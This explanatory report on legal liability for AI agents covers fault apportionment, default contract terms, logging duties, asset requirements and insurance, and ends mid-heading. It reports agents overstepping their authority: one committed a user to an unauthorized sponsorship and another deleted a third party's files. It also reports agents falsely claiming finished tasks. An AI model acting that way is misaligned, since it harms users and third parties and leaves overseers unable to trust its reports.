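Suppliers sometimes accept risk voluntarily. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment or settlement. The promise covered only customers who used the product's built-in guardrails and content filters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic soon made similar promises to business customers.

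Suppliers are well placed to control copyright risk because they choose the training data and design the filters, while a customer can rarely tell whether a paragraph copies someone's work. The condition about filters also gives customers a reason to take the precaution that is easy for them. A deployer could cover misdirected payments on similar terms, provided the customer left its spending limits on. However, payment losses vary more with the customer's business, so a single promise to all customers would be harder to price.

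### Why some defaults stick and others slip

Some defaults are harder to contract out of than others (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). Drafting costs explain some of the difference, but Ben-Shahar and Pottow (2006) argue in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* that a default can persist even when changing it costs almost nothing, because an unusual proposal makes the other side suspicious.

*任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響* (坂井 2009), a Japanese review of their article, gives the example of an athlete who wants guaranteed pay in case of injury. The athlete fears risk more than the team does, so both could gain by agreeing to a guarantee in return for lower pay. But where such clauses are rare, the team may infer that the athlete is prone to injury and demand a larger pay cut than the guarantee is worth, so the athlete doesn't ask for one. Where guarantees are normal, an athlete who offers to give one up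 may look healthy, but may also look unwilling to play hard.

The joinery firm could likewise look like a bad risk if it asked for extra cover. A deployer that openly proposed to remove cover could also make customers wonder what it knew about its agent.

That suspicion depends on customers noticing the proposal. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue that the cost of becoming informed can make a default "slippery", because people opt out without understanding what they give up. The legal scholar Lauren Willis reaches a related conclusion about "policy defaults", which lawmakers set to suit most people, hoping that only a minority with clear preferences will opt out (Credit Slips' *When Nudges Fail* (2013)). Willis examines conditions that include a firm that opposes the default and has access to consumers, a confusing decision, and consumers who are unsure what they want, all of which are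 present when a deployer sells agents by subscription.

Since 2010 a US federal rule has barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases unless the customer opts in. Banks promoted overdraft coverage heavily, and many of the customers who overdrew most often agreed to it.

### Whether standard terms should count

Fortnow and Kim, a computer scientist and a contracts scholar, propose stopping AI companies from using standard terms to escape liability. They argue that the Uniform Commercial Code balances the interests of buyers and sellers because experts representing many interests drafted it, whereas a company writes its terms of service alone. Users then lose the protection of commercial and tort law by accepting terms that few of them read, which Fortnow and Kim call "the contracts trap".

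The proposal has three parts. Product liability law would apply to all AI systems, tangible or not. The Uniform Commercial Code would apply to AI products, and by analogy to services where appropriate. Courts would enforce the parts of standard terms that license the software and govern its use, but not those that remove the customer's legal rights. Until specific regulation is in place, companies would be strictly liable when their AI products malfunction.

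ChatGPT and Google Sheets, an online spreadsheet, both came with an "as is" clause. Sheets rarely miscalculates, so the clause seldom matters. Generative AI makes significant errors and creates content of its own, so the same clause shifts much more risk to the user. The contrast with a spreadsheet is even stronger for an agent that can send money.

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that contracts are the best way for transacting parties to divide foreseeable harms. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each customer. An AI company might accept more risk for a florist than for a hospital, and companies would compete on the cover they offered. In exchange for taking part, they would be shielded from tort claims. A reader objects in a comment on the essay that the hardest liability cases involve injured third parties who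 have no contract with the developer, and that a mandatory rule would have to preserve their claims.

On contracts between a company and its customer, Ball's position and Fortnow and Kim's are closer than they look. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum contract standards and would require developers to publish information about reliability, which today's consumer terms do not provide. Fortnow and Kim object to terms that customers neither read nor negotiate, but their ban would block useful bargains, such as a discount for a firm whose accountant already checks every payment. An altering rule can allow that bargain while giving no effect to an exclusion the customer never read.

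### Four conditions compared

| Condition | What it reveals | What it costs | How a deployer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signature | That the term exists | A few seconds | Add it to a series of routine clicks |
| Stated failure rate | How often the agent fails | Measurement and updating | Define "failure" narrowly |
| Priced choice of cover | What the deployer charges to bear the risk | Running two plans | Overprice the plan with cover |
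| No opt-out for consumers | Nothing directly, though prices reflect risk | Cover for people who don't need it | Label consumers as businesses |

#### A separate signature

A signature shows that the customer had a chance to read a term, not that they understood it. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* cites research by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen in which only one or two in a thousand software shoppers opened the license agreement. Marotta-Wurgler also found that making buyers click "I agree" beside a link to the terms raised readership by only 0.36%.

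It would work better to make customers answer a question before they give up cover, such as "If the agent sends $20,000 to the wrong account, how much will we pay you?" In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers could each save $20 a year by giving up a check that prevents every loss. Half have accountants who would catch the errors anyway, so they would each gain $20. The other half would lose an average of $60, but believe that agents never make mistakes.

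| Condition for opting out | Customers with accountants | Mistaken customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click, at no cost | +$10,000 | −$20,000 | −$10,000 |
| A form that takes $15 of time | +$2,500 | −$27,500 | −$25,000 |
| A question that takes $2 of time and turns away 90% of mistaken customers | +$9,000 | −$3,000 | +$6,000 |
| No opt-out | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The form does worst because everyone expects to save $20 and so completes it. A burden deters people who expect to gain little, but it does not correct a mistake. The question does better than a ban as long as fewer than 75% of the customers who want to opt out are mistaken.

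Deployers could weaken the question by hinting at the answer or allowing unlimited attempts. A user's agent might also answer it while setting up an account, so the law should require the user to answer it personally.

#### A stated failure rate

A published failure rate lets customers compare agents, but its value depends on what counts as a failure. A deployer could leave out payments that a forged email caused, or count only errors that customers reported. A regulator or trade body would therefore need to define the measure. Customers would also need to see it when they choose a plan, in a usable form such as the expected yearly loss for a firm of their size.

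#### A priced choice between two levels of cover

Under this condition, a deployer could sell a plan with little cover only if it also offered one with more. Suppose a plan with a $240 cap costs $20 a month and one that covers losses up to $50,000 costs $26. The extra $72 a year implies that the deployer expects fewer than one customer in about 700 to suffer a $50,000 loss each year, because otherwise it would lose money on the cover. Customers can learn something about the risk from this price difference without understanding statistics.

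A deployer that did not want to sell cover could charge $500 a month for it. The law could prevent this by tying the price to the published failure rate, for instance by capping the charge at 1.5 times the expected payout. With a 1% failure rate, $20,000 of cover could then cost at most $300 a year.

This link would also discourage deployers from understating the rate. If the deployer claimed a rate of 0.2%, it could charge only $60 for cover that cost it an average of $200, so it would lose an average of $140 on each customer who bought it. The margin has to be wide enough to allow for riskier customers probably buying more cover. If hardly anyone buys cover, the deployer loses little by understating the rate, so audits would still be necessary.

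#### No opt-out for consumers

A ban on opting out protects people who would opt out without thinking, even if they had to sign for it and were shown the agent's failure rate and the price of cover. It also makes people with little at stake pay for cover, which is a reason to apply the ban only to a basic amount. For example, the law could guarantee that consumers get back up to $5,000 of any money an agent misdirected, and let them choose whether to buy more cover.

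Deployers might respond by asking every subscriber to tick a box marked "business use", so the definition of a consumer should depend on how the person actually uses the agent. Companies can manage different rules for different customers. OpenAI already has separate terms for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

A nine-person joinery firm falls between a consumer and a company with lawyers. *A Theory of Mandatory Rules* notes that a mandatory rule may allow opt-outs under strict conditions, and this would suit small firms. They could give up cover only after seeing the failure rate, getting a price for fuller cover and answering the question about a $20,000 mistake. For two large companies that negotiate their contract, a clear written clause should be enough.

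The same conditions should apply when a deployer changes its terms later. OpenAI promises in its terms to give users at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, and users who disagree must stop using the service. If continued use counted as consent, a deployer could sell an agent with full cover and remove it a month later.

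## Dividing the loss when several parties were careless

The joinery firm may have ignored a warning about changed bank details, while the accounting-software company let its agent accept them without a check. If a court finds both careless, it needs a rule for dividing the loss between them according to fault. Dividing the loss can keep both parties careful, but only if they can roughly predict their shares. American states use several methods, so the same findings can let a victim recover most of the loss in one state and nothing in another.

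### From percentages to dollars

In a negligence trial, the jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the fault. The effect of the victim's own share depends on the state:

- Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share. A victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000.
- Under contributory negligence, which survives in Maryland and a few other places, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing.
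- Under modified comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share until it reaches a threshold, beyond which the victim recovers nothing.

With a 50% bar, a victim who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Some states set the bar at 51% instead, so a victim who is 50% at fault recovers $50,000 and one who is 51% at fault recovers nothing.

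Other rules divide the remaining damages among the defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, and that defendant can then seek the others' shares from them. Some states compromise by imposing joint liability only on a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

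Suppose a stranger who loses $100,000 is 10% at fault, and the deployer and user share the rest of the fault. The table shows the most the stranger can collect from the deployer.

| Rule between defendants | Deployer 50%, user 40% | Deployer 51%, user 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint liability from 51% | $50,000 | $90,000 |

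If the deployer pays $90,000 in the last case, it can claim $39,000 back from the user. If the user has no money, one extra percentage point of fault costs the deployer $40,000.

In some states a jury can assign fault to a thief whom nobody has found. If the jury gave the thief 60% of the fault for the joinery firm's $20,000 loss, the deployer 30% and the firm 10%, the deployer would owe $6,000 under proportionate liability. Under joint liability it would also owe the thief's share, for a total of $18,000. The American Law Institute's restatement of apportionment law favors joint liability when the defendant carelessly failed to protect the victim from that specific crime. This is the better rule for forged invoices, because otherwise the deployer would owe less in cases where its missing safeguard mattered most.

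All these methods come from tort law. American courts generally don't reduce contract damages for the claimant's own carelessness, so the joinery firm might recover more by suing in contract. A default rule for agents should state whether the claimant's fault reduces damages in contract claims too. Otherwise the parties will argue about whether the claim belongs in contract or tort.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination suits

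Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out how to divide fault for automated decisions. It became law on May 14, 2026, and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, so it does not apply to a misdirected supplier payment.

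The act's rule on fault is narrower still, since it applies only to suits under state anti-discrimination law. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that small companies get no exemption. If the joinery firm were in Colorado and used software to rank job applicants, it would be covered.

The act treats the employer as a deployer and a company that sells such software as a developer, even if another company trained the underlying model. If both are at fault, the court must divide liability "based on their relative fault for the violation". The act creates no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules on it in place. It also doesn't reduce a claimant's damages because of the claimant's own fault unless existing law already does.

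A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A developer that markets a scheduling tool would not be liable under this section if an employer used it to reject job applicants. This gives developers a reason to describe intended uses narrowly. But a developer that marketed the tool for hiring could not avoid liability by prohibiting that use in its manual, because marketing a use is enough.

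#### The ban on indemnities

The act also voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer for discrimination resulting from its own acts or omissions. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the software company 40% at fault and the employer 60%. A clause requiring the employer to cover the software company's $40,000 would be void.

As an exception, a developer can enforce an indemnity if the deployer used the software for something the developer did not intend or offer. The developer must have given the deployer the documentation that the act requires, including known limitations and instructions for human review. The exception therefore works somewhat like a penalty default, because a developer that does not disclose this information loses the contractual protection.

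The ban is a mandatory rule about how the companies share the cost, which is unusual because the applicant's claim survives however they share it. It can still protect small employers from a seller that shifts its whole liability through standard terms, and it preserves the seller's reason to test for discrimination. But it also blocks some useful bargains, such as a seller promising to cover an employer's mistakes if the employer leaves certain safeguards on, as Microsoft does for copyright claims. Companies can still buy insurance against their own share.

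The state attorney general must adopt rules on the act's consumer disclosures and rights by January 1, and has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this statement is not binding. But the attorney general's discretion has little effect on how fault is divided, because the division applies in discrimination suits, which private claimants bring.

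### How mock jurors divided the fault

Percentages of fault are only as reliable as the judgment of the people who assign them. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how Americans would divide fault when an AI system contributed to a loss (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). An AI system cannot be sued, so any blame jurors would like to place on it has to go to someone else.

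Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, the researchers recruited US residents who spoke fluent English and had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants learned a simplified legal test of fault, defined as carelessness that caused foreseeable harm, and had to pass a quiz on it. After excluding people who failed both attention checks or appeared to use AI, the researchers had 199 participants. Each judged two of four invented cases, producing 398 records. The victim lost $100,000 in every case.

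| Case | What happened | Records that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with AI. A scammer used one to trick her husband into sending a ransom | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI-written diet, ignored its warning to see a doctor, and added a fast that the friend suggested | 9.5% |
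| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website. It deleted another business's files from their shared server | 37.1% |

Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that built and ran it, which the paper calls the deployer. They divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault. Finally, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into damages and divided fault a third time, using a calculator that showed the resulting damages.

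#### Where the AI's share went

About 36% of participants placed some fault on the AI system in at least one case. One person gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often moved part of its share to the victim or user. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it against two benchmarks. The difference is easy to see in three participants who judged the manuscript case, because they began with identical percentages.

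| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One blamed the victim and user much more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share, too much blame went to the user, the victim or both in 71 of 97 records (73%). The user alone received the excess in 31 records, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. If the AI's share should instead be divided in proportion to the other parties' shares, as American courts usually do when a defendant cannot pay, too much blame went to the user or victim in only 26 of 95 records (27%).

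The lower figure is safer to rely on, because the higher one counts participants as leaking blame even if they merely kept the other parties' shares in proportion. The lower figure may still include ordinary changes of mind, since no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. In the last row of the table, leakage raises the victim's share 15 points above what it would be if the deployer had absorbed the AI's fault. Under comparative negligence, that reduces the victim's recovery from $90,000 to $75,000.

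Courts can already add an employee's share of the fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury placed 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. A similar rule for agents could require jurors to count the agent's conduct as the deployer's, except when the user's instructions or settings caused the harm.

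#### Whether jurors aimed for the thresholds

For the final division, the researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to rules without thresholds. The others learned one rule with a threshold, such as a 50% bar on the victim's claim or joint liability from 51%. If jurors adjust their findings to get the result they want, more findings in the second group should cross the threshold.

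Participants who had learned about a threshold changed their finding to the other side of it in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nine of those ten changes helped the victim. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself, but together they made a finding on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

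One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar on recovery, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the case description mentioned no such promise. None of the participants who explained such a change mentioned the legal rule or the money.

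These results don't show that real juries would behave the same way. Participants worked alone, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and were better educated than a typical jury. Many had no reason to cross a threshold because their earlier percentages were far from it. For contributory negligence, only 23% of records were in the range the researchers had chosen as a good test. An earlier study of actual verdicts, by Eli Best and John Donohue, found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to place more than half the fault on the victim.

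A stronger objection to thresholds is that people's percentages are imprecise. Participants in the study answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm and whether it should or could have prevented it. When their answers made one party look worse than another, they gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time. When their answers about two parties were identical, the shares of fault they assigned were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Participants could rank the parties fairly well but could not measure fault finely enough for one percentage point to decide who gets $51,000.

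Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability when both the deployer and the user were careless. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim. Their cases also provide little evidence about how to divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer, because one company filled both roles in every case. Only the data-loss case clearly involved a delegated agent.

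### Factors for deciding whose fault it was

A jury also needs reasons for choosing one division over another. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) identifies five factors that tort law already uses and applies them to agents. One example is a case the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

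| Factor | Question for the court | Heyneman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who chose how to do the task? | He set the goal, and the agent chose whom to contact and what to offer |
| Authorization | Did the user permit this step? | He asked for a slot or meetings, and apparently not for a sponsorship |
| Reliance | Did someone act on what the agent told them? | He was asleep and followed no advice. This factor matters more when, for example, a lawyer files citations that an AI invented |
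| Foreseeability | Could someone have expected this kind of harm? | An agent that can negotiate without a spending limit may well agree to spend too much |
| Deviation | Was the step a means to the task or a new goal? | The sponsorship was an unauthorized way of getting him to Davos, so the agent was still doing the task |

When the agent's step served the task, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor, specifies a result, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Most of the responsibility would therefore fall on the companies that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or an approval request. Heyneman would share responsibility if he had knowingly given the agent broad authority to sign contracts or pay.

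If an agent abandons its task for a goal of its own, Yao would not hold the user liable, but would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Yao compares the agent to an employee who leaves work on a personal errand, whose employer is not liable for harm caused on the errand.

Both comparisons are limited because a human contractor or employee remains personally liable, whereas an agent cannot be. Making the developer or deployer liable instead is a policy decision that doesn't follow from the old rules. Strict product liability would also rarely cover a purely financial loss like Heyneman's.

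The factors indicate who should bear more of the loss, but they don't set percentages or determine how the developer and deployer should split their share. For example, if a court found Heyneman 20% at fault, he would recover €3,200 of a €4,000 loss. If he had switched off a spending cap after a clear warning, the court might find him 60% at fault, and he would recover nothing under a 50% bar.

### What the log must contain

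These factors are of little use without evidence of what happened. Yao would have courts use the agent's log to answer four questions. Did the user set an overall goal? Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible payment, without asking for confirmation?

To answer them in the joinery firm's case, a court would need several records.

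| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Permissions, and who last changed them | Whether the firm or the accounting-software company let the agent change bank details |
| The user's instructions | Whether the firm asked for every invoice to be paid or excluded some |
| Model version and settings | Whether the error began after the laboratory updated its model |
| Warnings, and when they appeared | Whether the firm learned of the new bank details before the payment |
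| Approvals, and what was on the screen | Whether someone approved this payment or only a general setting |
| Messages received and actions taken | Whether the forged email led to the change of account |

The software that carries out the agent's actions should create the log, because the agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In tests described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), agents sometimes reported finishing tasks when the computer's records contradicted them.

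Establishing what happened is harder when several agents are involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that when agents pass work to one another, no single record may contain the whole sequence, so investigators may have to reconstruct it. If the bookkeeping agent asked another company's agent to verify the new bank details, each company's log might show only part of the exchange. A shared transaction number in both logs would let a court match the entries.

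#### Who should keep it

The deployer is usually the best party to keep the main log. Its software already handles the instructions, permissions and payments, so recording them takes little extra work, while the joinery firm cannot record what happens on the deployer's servers. The developer should record changes to the model, and a bank will have its own payment records.

Colorado's act similarly divides record-keeping between developers and deployers. Developers must keep records for at least three years, including version identifiers and lists of changes, and deployers must keep records showing that they complied. But the act does not expressly require a record of each instruction, warning or approval, and it creates no presumption of fault against a company whose records are missing.

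The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, since the deployer may be the defendant. Yao would require logs that reveal any later alteration. Giving the user a copy soon after each payment would be another safeguard. A complete log contains private emails and bank details, so the law should limit how long companies keep it and who can read it.

### Presuming fault when the log is missing

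When a log is missing, a court can let the jury infer that it would have hurt the case of the party that should have kept it, or it can shift the burden of proof so that this party has to prove it was careful. Yao supports either response against whoever controlled the logging system. The EU's new product liability directive has a related rule, under which a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required.

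A default rule is more predictable if it shifts the burden of proof than if it leaves the inference to a jury. The rule also has to specify how much fault the court will presume. Suppose proportionate liability applies, a stranger loses $100,000, and a complete log would show that the deployer was 80% at fault and the user 20%.

| What the court presumes without a log | Deployer owes with the log | Deployer owes without it |
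|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the stranger cannot prove fault | $80,000 | $0 |
| Equal fault | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| The deployer was entirely at fault | $80,000 | $100,000 |

Only the last presumption gives this deployer a reason to keep the log. If the loss is split equally when nobody knows what happened, a deployer that was more than half at fault pays less by not keeping a log that would show it, even though an equal split looks fair.

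Presuming full fault will sometimes be unfair to the deployer. If innocent technical failures destroyed the logs for 1% of such losses, and deployers were on average 50% at fault in those cases, the presumption would overcharge them by $500 per $100,000 loss, averaged over all such losses. That is a modest price for having logs in the other 99% of cases, and keeping backup copies would reduce it. The deployer should also be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as the user's emails.

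The presumption should apply only to records a party could have kept. A joinery firm that subscribes to an agent shouldn't lose its claim because the deployer's server failed. If the firm runs the agent on its own computers, it is also the deployer and should keep the log itself. To do so, a small firm would need software that records the agent's actions automatically. The supplier could provide that software more cheaply than each customer could build it.

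Two companies that negotiate their contract could choose a different arrangement, such as having an independent firm store the log for both. But a deployer should not be able to write into a subscriber's standard terms that its own records are conclusive, because the subscriber could not then challenge a log the deployer had altered.

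## Making sure the liable party can pay

A court may find a deployer entirely at fault for a $100,000 loss, but the victim will recover little if the deployer has only $5,000 in assets. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Such a party also has less reason to prevent losses larger than its assets, because it can't lose more than it owns.

### How a lack of assets weakens liability

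*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) points out that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Suppose a deployer has $1 million in assets, and its agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing strangers $20 million of harm. Suppose also that a precaution costing $5,000 a year would remove the risk.

- Expected harm to strangers: 0.1% × $20 million = $20,000 a year
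- The deployer's own expected loss: 0.1% × $1 million = $1,000 a year

The deployer declines the precaution, although it would save society $15,000 a year. Spending the $5,000 would make sense for the deployer only if it had at least $5 million to lose. The deployer may also run an agent that costs society more than it earns. If the agent earned only $3,000 a year, it would not be worth running even with the precaution, but the deployer could skip the precaution and still expect to keep $2,000.

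Shavell finds that a negligence rule reduces the problem. Suppose the $5,000 precaution only halved the risk. Under strict liability, the deployer would still pay for the remaining accidents, so it would need $10 million in assets before the precaution paid off. Under negligence, a careful deployer owes nothing, so $5 million would be enough. The deployer with $1 million in assets would still decline the precaution under either rule.

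It probably won't buy full insurance voluntarily either. At a fair price, $20 million of cover would cost $20,000 a year, and 95% of that premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Competition makes this worse. A well-funded deployer spends $5,000 on the precaution and adds it to its prices. The $1 million deployer has an expected loss of only $1,000, so it can skip the precaution and charge less. A developer that is liable when it sells directly, but not for its customers' agents, may even prefer to sell only through thinly funded deployers.

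A rule that makes the developer liable unless the deployer was careless has the same gap. The stranger can collect $20 million from the developer if the deployer was careful, but only $1 million from the deployer if it was careless.

### Four remedies

#### Back-up liability

Under back-up liability, a better-funded party pays whatever the first party cannot. The deployer would still lose its own $1 million first, but the developer would have to pay the other $19 million. The developer's expected cost would then be $19,000 a year, so it would gain by making the $5,000 precaution a condition of using its model.

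This depends on the developer being able to check how careful the deployer is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that a back-up party can directly improve the other party's care only if it can observe that care. Otherwise it can do little but charge more, which leaves the deployer with less to lose. A developer can require spending limits in its contract but may not know if the deployer later switches them off.

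The developer may also limit its own assets to avoid paying. Shavell cites research finding that companies facing back-up liability may reduce their capital. A developer could license models for payment agents through a subsidiary with few assets, which would again leave the liable party unable to pay. A statute could prevent this by making the parent company liable for the subsidiary's share.

#### Compulsory insurance

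If the law requires the deployer to buy $20 million of insurance and the insurer can verify the precaution, spending $5,000 on the precaution cuts the premium from $20,000 to almost nothing, so the deployer spends it.

Compulsory insurance can make the agent more dangerous if the insurer cannot verify precautions. Suppose the precaution cost only $800. The uninsured deployer would take it to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. A fully insured deployer would not, because the insurer would cover the loss and the premium would be the same either way. A deductible would restore some of the deployer's incentive by making it bear the first part of any loss.

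Shavell also argues that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm harms only its own customers, because customers who know the risk will take it into account before they buy. This supports letting Visa and BILL make their own arrangements. The argument is weaker for the joinery firm, which doesn't know the agent's error rate or how much money the accounting-software company has.

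#### Bonds and escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the deployer's money to compensate any victims. With a surety bond, a financial company promises to pay victims and then recovers the money from the deployer. Both keep the deployer's money at risk, so the deployer still has a reason to be careful.

Large escrow deposits are expensive. A $5 million deposit would make the $5,000 precaution just worthwhile, but if locking up the money cost 4% a year, the deployer would pay $200,000 a year to deal with an expected harm of $20,000. Escrow suits small, frequent losses better; for example, a $100,000 deposit could cover five misdirected payments of $20,000.

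#### Minimum capital

A law could instead require every deployer to own at least $5 million. That would also be just enough to make the precaution worthwhile, though victims of a $20 million accident would still be left $15 million short. The requirement would exclude some companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case, and owners could withdraw the money after an inspection.

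Shavell gives an example in which an activity has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, however careful people are. Some people gain 15 from the activity and others gain 5. Since the expected loss is 10, only those who gain 15 should go ahead. A capital requirement of 50 deters people who gain 5, but it also bars people who gain 15 and own less than 50. Compulsory insurance costs everyone 10, which also deters people who gain 5 but lets people who gain 15 take part with assets of only 10.

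Capital requirements can work better when insurers cannot observe care. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution that costs 2.49 cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 15% to 10%. Someone with 50 to lose takes the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. If the law requires about 87 in assets and insurance combined, the premium leaves that person with about 46 to lose. The precaution then reduces their expected loss by only 2.32, so they stop taking it.

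### Models with no supplier to sue

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A deployer that builds an agent on one may have no contract with the developer, who may be abroad and have no record of the download. Someone else may have removed the model's safeguards. In such cases it is not obvious who should bear back-up liability.

The law can still require deployers to carry insurance, but insurers may find the policies hard to price. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, warns that insurers struggle to verify the safety of open-source models because third parties can modify them. Platforms could help by asking for proof of insurance before admitting an agent, much as Billtrust already verifies BILL's agent. These checks would not stop someone from running an uninsured agent on a home computer and using it to harass strangers.

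*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), by Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, raises a similar problem with users who deliberately misuse AI. A terrorist group is unlikely to have assets that courts can reach, and the threat of damages is unlikely to deter it.

A legislature could set up a compensation fund for victims who have nobody to pursue. Several American states have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers, and Shavell notes that car insurers contribute to New Jersey's. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault schemes that would compensate victims of AI agents quickly, without deciding who was to blame. But a fund that charges every deployer the same levy gives them no reason to be careful. Insured companies would also pay for harm that uninsured ones cause.

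### What insurers cover in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they could cover a loss caused by AI if they insured that type of loss. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the move to address AI explicitly with a change about 20 years ago, when insurers realized that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies.

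In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table is based on the description by the office's parent company, Verisk, in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

| Form | Type of cover | Harm it excludes |
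|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The products form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is worded broadly. It applies to harm "arising out of" any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That definition includes almost every agent built on a language model.

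"Personal and advertising injury" normally includes defamation, so either general liability form could remove cover for a false accusation of fraud. General liability insurance does not usually cover purely financial losses such as the joinery firm's $20,000, so the accounting-software company would claim under its professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions cover. Another insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for that type of policy.

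PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. An insurer with approval may still not have added the exclusion to its customers' policies. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusion forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

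*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. A deployer may therefore not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

#### Policies written for agents

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for businesses that use agents, available from January 1, 2027. The policy applies to an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or being manipulated. It can cover money the business cannot recover, so it might reimburse the joinery firm for its misdirected payment. It can also cover third-party claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury and property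 damage. Defamation is not on the announced list, so the policy might not cover the falsely accused man's claim.

Other policies depend on who built the model or whether the agent has passed tests. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policies covers risks such as contaminated training data, but the Geneva Association says it mainly suits companies that develop and deploy their own models and may not cover users of services such as ChatGPT. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained insurance after its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and were certified under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include the price or limit of the cover.

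The Geneva Association expects insurers to charge high premiums and set low coverage limits because they are uncertain about these risks. Small firms may find these terms especially hard to accept. Insurers may also require audits, certification, incident reports or restrictions on how a company uses its AI.

### Whether premiums track safety

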